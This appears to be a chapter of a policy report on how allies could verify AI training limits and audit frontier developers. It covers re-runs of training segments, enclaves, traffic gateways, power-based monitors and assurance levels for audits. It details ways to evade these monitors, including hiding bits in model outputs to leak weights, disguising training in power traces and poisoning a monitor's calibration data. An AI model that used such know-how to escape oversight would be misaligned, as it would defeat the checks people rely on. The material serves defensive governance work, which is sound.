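To test whether a log is true, a trusted machine can repeat a small part of the declared work and compare the results. Take the training run used earlier to illustrate declarations, in which 100,000 chips perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An audit of its log could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the order of the data, the starting weights and any random numbers the run will use.
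2. Every 250 seconds, the developer saves the state of the training and commits to the saved copy. This divides the run into 10,000 segments of 10^22 FLOP each.
3. After the run, the auditor chooses segments at random. The developer could not have known the choice when making the commitments.
4. The developer sends the saved state and data for each chosen segment, in encrypted form, to a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the commitments and repeats the training.
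5. The cluster reports whether its result matches the next saved copy, then erases everything.

Suppose that the developer diverted the chips to a secret project for a tenth of the run, and invented 1,000 segments to cover the gap. If the auditor re-runs k segments, the chance of choosing at least one false one is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k.

With 30 segments, the chance is 96 per cent. The re-run takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the original computation, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would finish it in about nine days. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the cluster's chips would cost about $31 million, excluding the building and its security.

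Smaller lies take much longer to find. If 1 per cent of the segments were false, the auditor would need about 300 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which would take the same cluster 87 days. If only one segment were false, 300 re-runs would miss it 97 times out of 100. The developer would also have to store the saved copies, which would take up 100,000 terabytes if each were 10 terabytes. Saving fewer copies would reduce the storage needed, but each segment would take longer to repeat.

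Comparing results is also difficult because two computers can get different answers from the same calculation even when no one has cheated. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many thousands of processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run.

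*LLM-42* (2026) addresses this problem for inference, when a trained model answers users. The system generates text quickly, checks it in a repeatable way before releasing it, and goes back to correct any mismatch. *DiFR* (2025) instead replays the model's answers with the same random numbers and allows for small differences. It reports detecting even subtle errors in a provider's model setup, but did not test speculative decoding, a way to speed up answers. An auditor of training would likewise need a tolerance wide enough to accept rounding differences but narrow enough to catch a false segment.

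### What the re-run proves

If all 30 segments match, the auditor knows that the declared code and data produced those results. The auditor also has good evidence about the rest of the log, because a log with a tenth of its segments invented would pass only about 4% of the time.

The test does not show that the chips did nothing else. Suppose each segment really took 225 of its 250 seconds, and the developer used the other 25 for the secret project. The project would get the same tenth of the computing time as before, about 10^25 FLOP, but every segment in the log would be genuine and every re-run would succeed. To catch this, the auditor would have to time the work on the same kind of chips, and the operator could still blame the extra time on slow connections.

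A random sample also would not reveal where the starting weights came from. A developer could secretly train a model elsewhere and present it as the beginning of a new run. The auditor should therefore always check the starting weights, for instance by regenerating them from the committed random numbers. Another gap is that the auditor may not recognise code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. The re-run also cannot show whether the model that customers use is the one in the log, but the auditor could check this separately by comparing hashes of the weights.

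A mathematical proof could in principle replace the re-run and reveal even less, but such proofs are not yet a safe substitute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research in which a "hollow" model could pass proofs of inference with little computation.

### Attestation by the chip

Hardware can also certify a computation while it happens. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software running in an enclave. An enclave is a sealed-off part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

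The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from them. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software and signs a report of the hashes. The auditor checks the signature, confirms that the report includes a random number the auditor has just supplied, and compares the hashes with those of software that outsiders can inspect. If all three checks pass, the auditor can send confidential data into the enclave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version whose report also covers a hash of the input and output, which ties a particular answer to a particular program.

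Enclaves are well suited to safety tests, because the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a commercial model, in which Google put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on Nvidia H100 hardware. Outside organisations supplied private test questions, including a set from the industry body MLCommons and a set from Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

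The evaluators tested Google's model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first such test to protect both a company's advanced proprietary model and another organisation's closed benchmark. An earlier pilot, run in 2024 by the British AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

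Both sides may also want to hide their code, which makes it hard to agree on what the enclave should run. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its program, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

The guarantee fails if the hardware manufacturer and the cloud provider work together. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chip makers not helping Google. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, so a European auditor who used attestation to check an American laboratory would be relying on companies under the jurisdiction of the inspected state.

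Scale is the other obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that enclaves suit limited checks on single chips better than full frontier training runs, which would need protection across a whole cluster. Customers can't yet demand this evidence even for ordinary use of a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the interfaces four vendors use to sell access to AI and found that none offered Nvidia's enclave features, although the H100 and newer B200 chips support them.

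### Recording what enters and leaves

A secret model is much less useful if nobody can get it out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway, based on this idea, that would carry all traffic between the cluster and the outside world. The gateway would hash the content and send only the hashes to the auditor, who could later challenge the developer to produce the data behind some of them. A separate secure facility would then check whether the declared work could have generated that data.

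A cheater might hide messages in details that the hashes do not cover, such as spare fields in the data packets or the pauses between them. The gateway would overwrite the spare fields with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. Each side would commit to a number before either revealed its own, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the random numbers.

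Neither side has to trust the other's processors in this design. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side a copy of the signal. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that the developer has not altered them.

The largest leak would be through the model's answers. Because re-runs have to allow for small differences, the operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at one step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the operator controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. A cheat who faked hardware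 failures at a normal rate could send out only about one kilobit a day.

The gateway also does not detect the secret computation, so a project that needed to send out only a short result could still succeed. The arrangement depends on inspectors making sure that the building has no other connection.

### Power and other physical signals

Every operation uses electricity, and an auditor can measure how much without seeing any data. Training draws power in a recognisable pattern because the chips repeatedly calculate intensively, exchange results and update the weights. A model that serves customers draws power less regularly.

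*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the counters that Nvidia chips already have for power, temperature, memory and similar measures. A classifier using these readings detected AI training on nine kinds of chip with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the counters, and ensuring this would require hardware protections.

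An external probe avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models, in five-second samples. They then tried four ways to disguise training. For three of these, their detector caught the training in at least 99 per cent of cases, even when it had not seen that disguise before. In the fourth, the operator trained only a small add-on to a model and mixed the training with ordinary inference. The detector caught this in 48 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and in at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights update. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so even the best of them would have made a secret project longer and more expensive.

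In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor to recognize the electrical pattern of permitted work, rather than that of forbidden training, and to raise an alarm when the pattern didn't match. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden within permitted work on one chip, typically after three seconds. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

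The weak point is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It showed no sign of failure and still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the monitor with both hidden and ordinary training.

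An alliance might prefer one power meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that a meter taking at least two readings a second could track the repeating pattern of power use in a large training run. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also raised the computation needed to reach a given result by 93 to 267 per cent.

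A power meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and his co-authors found that the energy an Nvidia A100 chip used per operation varied by a factor of about two depending on the numbers it was processing, even at the same precision. An operator can therefore claim to be processing numbers that take more energy, process ones that take less, and use the energy saved for secret work.

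Hidden work is measured here as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran declared work at full capacity. In one demonstration, a cheating run hid 0.41 of that capacity while using the same energy as an honest one. The theoretical upper limit was 1.16, which can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. Re-running the declared work would reduce the limit to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knew the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably show. Adding all the further restrictions considered lowered the limit to 0.059.

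Even that last figure would leave room for about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if it held for 100,000 chips, which nobody has shown. That is almost half the 10^26 threshold. Power readings are therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for proving that an operator stayed below a limit.

### What exists and what remains a design

The recent work ranges from a live trial to drawings:

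| Work | Status and hardware | Errors | Overhead or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues | Live trial of one model in an H100 enclave | Not a detection test | Under 5%, a figure from earlier work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Experiment on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, up to eight at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | No measurable slowdown |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Experiment on one H200 with an external probe | 97% accuracy on models new to the detector | Physical access to the chip |
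| Kimpson | Experiment on one H200 with an external probe | At least 99.9% of training samples caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Witnessed recordings of all permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues, energy limits | Measurements on individual A100s | Hidden work of 0.41 to 1.16 times capacity possible | Re-runs and clock readings for a tighter limit |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught, 1% false alarms | One meter |
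| Cankaya and colleagues | Design with a slow software simulation | No hardware test | A small engineering team for a few months |

None of these tests used a cluster like those that train frontier models. Kimpson's experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The software simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues point out that engineers have already built similar filters for connections of that speed, but nobody has assembled their complete device.

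One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip in a laboratory. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor and the same alarm rate, the auditor would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but operators would clearly have to combine readings across many chips before calling an inspector.

### The mutually verified data centre

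The Oxford proposal by Harack and colleagues combines several of these methods. Simple verification devices in each monitored data centre would commit to the traffic crossing a "digital perimeter" around the cluster. A second data centre, which both sides had examined and accepted, would receive confidential samples, test them against the rules and release only the findings. It would have the same role as the trusted cluster in the training example, but could serve every member of an agreement.

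Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that the plan would still work if conditions turned out badly: training would be scattered across data centres, algorithms would improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a future treaty might have to cover even those secret uses in detail. An alliance that limited its audits to commercial developers could drop the last assumption and accept simpler equipment.

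The five years of serious effort they allow for would have to include major investment in this equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about the trusted facility. Governments might have to build it in a neutral country, and gaining confidence in its chips could take years of joint work. Open processor designs exist, but they are far slower than the best AI chips.

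### Trusting the verifying hardware

The main objection to all of these technical methods is that they depend on equipment both sides have to trust. A device made by the inspected country could falsify the results, and one made by the auditor's country could copy the weights. The same suspicion applies to every company that designed, manufactured or delivered a component.

One answer is for engineers from both sides to develop an open design for the device together and order more devices than they need. After delivery, they would draw some at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the design. They would seal and install the rest. If a supplier had altered 50 devices in a batch of 1,000, examiners who cut open 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device. If the supplier had altered only one, the chance would be 6 per cent, so the system should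 never depend on a single device.

Picking an altered device helps only if the examiners can recognise the alteration. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could change the impurities that make a transistor work without changing the visible layout, or replace a chip inside its package. Baker and colleagues list comparing scanned circuits with their designs among the problems researchers still have to solve.

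Another answer is to reduce the need for trust. The optical splitters in the gateway let each side check the other's equipment from outside. Hashing is simple, so the devices that do it can use older, simpler chips that are easier to examine. It is harder to use such chips for re-runs, because the trusted cluster must be powerful enough to repeat part of a frontier training run.

Members should also decide who can switch the equipment off. Baker and colleagues warn that some verification devices could also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such use. Without that rule, the member that controlled the devices might be able to shut down an ally's AI industry.

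### What allies could use first

Allies can begin with commitments, which need only ordinary software. During training, developers could send hashes of their training logs and saved weights to an office outside their control. Auditors would not need a trusted data centre straight away, because they could test the logs and weights against the hashes years later if the developer had kept the files. Without commitments made during training, auditors would have no reliable history to examine, even with better methods.

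The first re-runs could take place on the developer's own machines, so the weights would never leave the building. Inspectors would choose the segments, watch the staff load the committed files and compare the hashes. This is weaker than a re-run on trusted hardware because the host could still tamper with the machines. However, a cheat would have to prepare convincing false results for segments chosen without warning. Rivals might reject this arrangement, but allies whose engineers already work together could reasonably accept it as a trial.

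Members could already use enclaves to run safety tests on models small enough to fit in them. They could also put external power meters on a few clusters and treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as a finding. They could start whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and having independent experts try to defeat the technical systems. Allies could do both on real clusters before relying on the results.

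Allies could do re-runs more cheaply if they built a joint data centre, as Abecassis and colleagues propose for bridge powers, and reserved a thousand of its chips for the purpose. They would still need to isolate those chips from the joint project's engineers, some of whom might work for competitors of the company under audit.

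## Using company auditors and national AI institutes

Private companies build most frontier AI, so anyone checking a training run will usually need a company's records. An alliance can send its own auditors into those companies, or it can accept the results of audits that each member arranges at home.

### Direct audits and domestic audits

In a direct audit, an alliance inspectorate or a firm it hires examines the developer and reports to all the members. Every developer faces the same tests, and no government can soften a finding before the other members read it. The legal difficulty is that an international body cannot enter a private office unless the host country's law allows it, a problem the Western European Union never fully solved. Members could instead make a developer's consent a condition of buying advanced chips or selling to allied governments.

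With domestic audits, each member either requires its developers to hire an approved auditor or has a national AI institute audit them. The alliance reviews the reports and the methods behind them. Fewer foreigners see developers' secrets, but partners have to trust a government to be strict with companies it wants to succeed.

Under either design, allies would have to share results, because few people can do this work. The organisations that specialise in assessing the safety of frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on it (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Suppose there are 300, and a thorough audit takes ten of them six months, or five staff-years. Auditing ten developers once would take 50 staff-years. If twelve allies each insisted on a separate audit of every developer, the audits would take 600 staff-years, twice what the whole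 workforce could supply in a year.

### Four levels of assurance

Partners who share an audit need to know how much confidence to place in it. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose in a January 2026 paper. Several members of the group work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. The group defines a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

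| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Finds glaring problems in one system, but relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key models, samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Finds negligence and selective reporting, but can miss hidden projects and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
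| 3, high | Several years | Everything in all models, and the authority to examine any system or decision | Finds most concealment, but can miss sabotaged monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Level 3 access, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice visits | Finds even fairly small hidden training runs by a determined cheat | Several million dollars a year |

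The cost figures are rough estimates, but $1 million for a level 2 audit would be about 0.2 per cent of the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues give for the hardware and electricity of a leading training run in 2025.

At level 1, the auditors query the model much as a customer would, but they can also switch off some safety filters and read the model's intermediate reasoning. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would have little basis for judging the company's other models. According to the paper, one of the first audits at this level was a review by METR, an American non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

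Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff whether managers follow the written release procedure. At level 3, a lead auditor stays for years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must also pay the auditor.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It suggests that "leading" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best available. The paper estimated that level 2 would become practical in the first half of 2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, it said, provided that large investments began soon.

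Neither recommended level would be enough to enforce a limit on training runs. If allies agreed that nobody may start a run above 10^26 FLOP without notice, they would want to know about runs that a company had left out of its records. The paper lists these among the things level 2 cannot detect. Auditors would need level 3, where they account for all of the company's compute, to state that no undisclosed run had exceeded the threshold. Allies that start with the lower levels can check safety tests and security procedures, but they will need other evidence about undisclosed runs.

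Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A company may guard its public chatbot well while its engineers use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. It may protect the interface that customers use but store the model weights on a poorly defended server. Changing settings after the audit can make the tested product behave differently. Two components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, for example when a company connects a model to tools that let it act on the internet. A partner government should therefore not treat a clean report on one model as a clean report on the developer.

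### What level 4 would need

Level 4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confidence, which would hold even if a well-resourced company took every opportunity to deceive its auditors. To reach it, auditors must solve three problems. They must be sure they have seen everything that matters, even though an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They must see enough to reach a conclusion without exposing the secrets mixed in with the evidence. And they must keep their conclusions current even though a company can switch off a safeguard in seconds.

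The equipment described in the previous section and the destructive tests of sample chips are part of the answer. The human arrangements are just as demanding. Several audit teams, chosen independently and sharing no tools or suppliers, would each check the company. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, employees could earn rewards for reporting unaccounted compute, and specialists would try to fool the verification system.

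Governments would probably have to take part, because private auditors have no power to enforce a finding and no access to national security information. The audit teams might also need security-cleared members from several countries. Even then, they could miss a completely new method of evasion.

The paper's level 4 is meant for cases such as cooperation between the United States and China, and allies may not always need it. A level 3 audit can fail if someone has sabotaged the monitoring equipment, altered the chips before delivery or drawn several parties into a conspiracy. A company would find these things hard to do alone but much easier with its government's help, because a state can pressure suppliers and auditors and classify the evidence. Allies who worry only about a careless or greedy company could reasonably settle for level 3. If they suspect that a member's government would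 help the company cheat, they need level 4 or something close to it.

### Audits in the United States

Most leading developers are American, so the value of domestic audits to an alliance depends largely on American law and practice. As of December 2026, these provide one state mandate that has not yet begun, another state's rules for auditors, and several voluntary promises.

Illinois passed the audit mandate in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, and must have technical expertise in frontier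 model safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law contains detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest.

The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain every deviation. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help a partner that later questioned a finding.

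Much of the audit is a test of the company's own safety framework, which describes its danger thresholds and how it protects its model weights. A company that promises less could therefore pass more easily. The penalties for skipping the audit are also small, at up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first fine exceeds the estimated price of a level 1 audit but may be less than that of a level 2 audit.

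The Illinois audits may also face a federal challenge before they start. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). He named Illinois among the states whose separate approvals he objected to.

California has focused on the supply of auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. Senate Bill 813 covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A March draft, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and put a state agency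 in charge of reports of misconduct. A registry like this could save allies from vetting every American auditor themselves, if they accept California's standards.

At federal level, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the president on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its terms. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, assign an internal team to check those controls, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. A board committee at each company will receive the reports. The four steps do not give an ally, or even the American government, a right to read the reports.

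Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, questioned whether it is wise to rely so heavily on self-policing. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

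- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards they could test the companies against. They could spend that month learning how the companies work, but they would have little to measure compliance against in an early report.

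Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Brundage and colleagues describe embedded auditors as people with at least the access of an ordinary employee. They note that American regulators use the same approach at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. An embedded evaluator could notice within days a change that an annual auditor would learn about months later. But bank and nuclear regulators have legal authority, while a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. Evaluators who share an office with engineers for years may also come to see problems as the engineers do.

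The federal government also reviews advanced models under a voluntary framework, which it finished by 1 August 2026 in response to a June presidential order, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials briefed leading companies on it but did not publish it. Smaller American developers complained about the secrecy, which is also a problem for allies because they cannot judge whether an American review is as strict as their own without reading the criteria.

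### The European Commission as a direct auditor

The European Commission is an examiner that belongs to no single member state. Its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. Independent scientists on an official panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.

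To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Afterwards it can require the developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a few million dollars in Illinois.

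This is the closest existing model for direct audits by an alliance. A single body applies one set of rules in 27 countries, and the developer cannot choose its examiner. However, the law does not schedule regular evaluations, so a developer with convincing paperwork might never face one unless someone raised an alarm. The rules also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has much less power over a model that a developer keeps in its own laboratory.

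An accompanying code of practice fills part of the gap. Developers that sign it agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, and regulators then presume that they comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Many of the companies the Commission supervises are American, so from Washington's point of view it is more like a foreign regulator than a shared inspectorate. An alliance that gave similar powers to a joint body would have to let the United States help appoint that body's leaders.

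### Institutes that test together

National AI institutes are a middle option, because they are public bodies with technical staff and can work with one another. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some of these tests, developers gave the testers more access than ordinary customers have, including access to the model's reasoning and internal documents.

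An international network of national AI institutes began in 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, they tested two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safeguards that worked in one language were sometimes weaker in another, and automated grades did not always match those of human reviewers. A Korean or French authority would therefore have good reason to run some tests of its own before accepting an audit conducted entirely in English.

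The exercise announced in July 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and another covered cyberattacks. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently. Brundage and colleagues list nine participants, including every member of the network except the United States. If the country with the most frontier developers stays out of joint tests, its partners lose their best opportunity to compare methods with it.

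In these exercises, the institutes examined models but not the developers' chips, compute records or protection of weights, which an alliance would also need to check. Governments also publish little about their own tests. The British institute, which publishes more than most, had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American centre had far fewer resources.

### When one ally can accept another's audit

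Under mutual recognition, each member accepts another's audit as if its own auditors had done it. This requires common standards, access to the auditors' working papers, and a way to review the auditors.

Standards differ even within the United States. Illinois and California define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, while New York sets the casualty threshold at 100 people. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore face the Commission's strictest rules but be exempt from an Illinois audit.

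Allies need to agree on what an audit covers and how deep it goes, even if their laws differ. One member's auditors might report no serious problem after three weeks at level 1, and another's might report the same after two years at level 3. Each report should therefore give its assurance level, the model versions examined and anything the auditors did not see. Brundage and colleagues also warn that there are not yet any generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Illinois has told its auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and the profession has about a year to develop them.

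Working papers are the notes, test results and calculations behind a finding. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach a similar conclusion, but a partner that receives only the redacted summary has to trust the finding.

Financial auditing provides a precedent. For years China refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects auditors, see the working papers of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 American law put those companies at risk of removal from the stock exchanges. In 2022 China let the PCAOB's inspectors examine eight audits by two large firms. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of them, which investors could not have seen from the published audit reports.

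Export controls can also stop foreign AI auditors from seeing technical information. In June 2026, an order cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's latest models. Under an order like that, a Dutch reviewer could not even use a model that an American auditor had approved. Members would need a standing exemption for reviewers from allied countries, or the reviewers would have to work in a secure room in the developer's country.

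The review of auditors could follow the PCAOB's example. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit body for AI that would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single country controlled it. The body could test an auditor by giving a second team the same access and comparing their conclusions. If the two teams often disagreed, partners would have reason to doubt the firm's other audits.

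### Paying the auditors and finding enough of them

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it after an unfavourable report. AI evaluators have another reason to be lenient, because they need the developer's permission to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients.

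Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist audit firm could hardly stay below those limits. If a firm worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equal fees, each would provide about 17 per cent of its income. The firm would need at least seven such clients to get below 15 per cent and eleven to get below 10 per cent.

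An alliance could avoid this problem by collecting a levy from developers and paying the auditors itself. Illinois already allows its agency to divide the cost of administering the law among large developers, although each developer still hires its own auditor. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Evidence on how well these alternatives work is limited, and the paper does not choose between them. A levy would move the problem to whoever awards the contracts, who might favour auditors from their own country.

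Independence rules make the staff shortage worse. Many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it or have recently worked there. Under the paper's proposal, anyone with such shares could not lead an audit of that company, but recent employees could do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their ties. The paper also suggests training university researchers as part-time auditors. Some audit firms may refuse the riskiest work, because a developer could sue them over a report that lowered its share price. Governments could protect auditors who follow accepted practice, as long as negligent ones remained liable.

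### National champions

Better pay and training will not help if a government wants its leading company to pass. The government can make passing easier without falsifying anything, by accepting a low assurance level, approving a lenient auditor or classifying unfavorable evidence as a national security secret. It can also decline to make a voluntary system mandatory. A partner reading the final report might not notice any of this.

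Direct audits give a government fewer opportunities to interfere, but it can still refuse to let the auditors in. The best safeguard for domestic audits is probably to have a team from another member repeat some of them. Approving a weak report would then be riskier for a government, because the foreign team might go through the same records. The team should preferably come from a country without a competing developer.

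Partners also need a way to respond when a member withholds working papers. American inspectors got access to Chinese audits because Chinese companies wanted to keep selling shares in New York. In an AI alliance, the United States would more often be asked to open its files. The European Union could make access to its market depend on whether the United States agreed. Smaller allies would have little to bargain with unless several of them agreed to refuse recognition together.

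## Finding undeclared chips and projects

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities twice a year while the government ran a secret weapons programme in buildings they never entered. An AI alliance would repeat the mistake if its auditors checked only the chips that members declared.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Iraq's main declared facilities were at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

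When governments negotiated the standard nuclear inspection agreement around 1970, some feared industrial espionage, so they limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. They also assumed that few states could afford a separate set of secret plants and that others would easily notice one, according to the Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*. Iraq built such plants far from its declared sites and did other secret work at the declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter.

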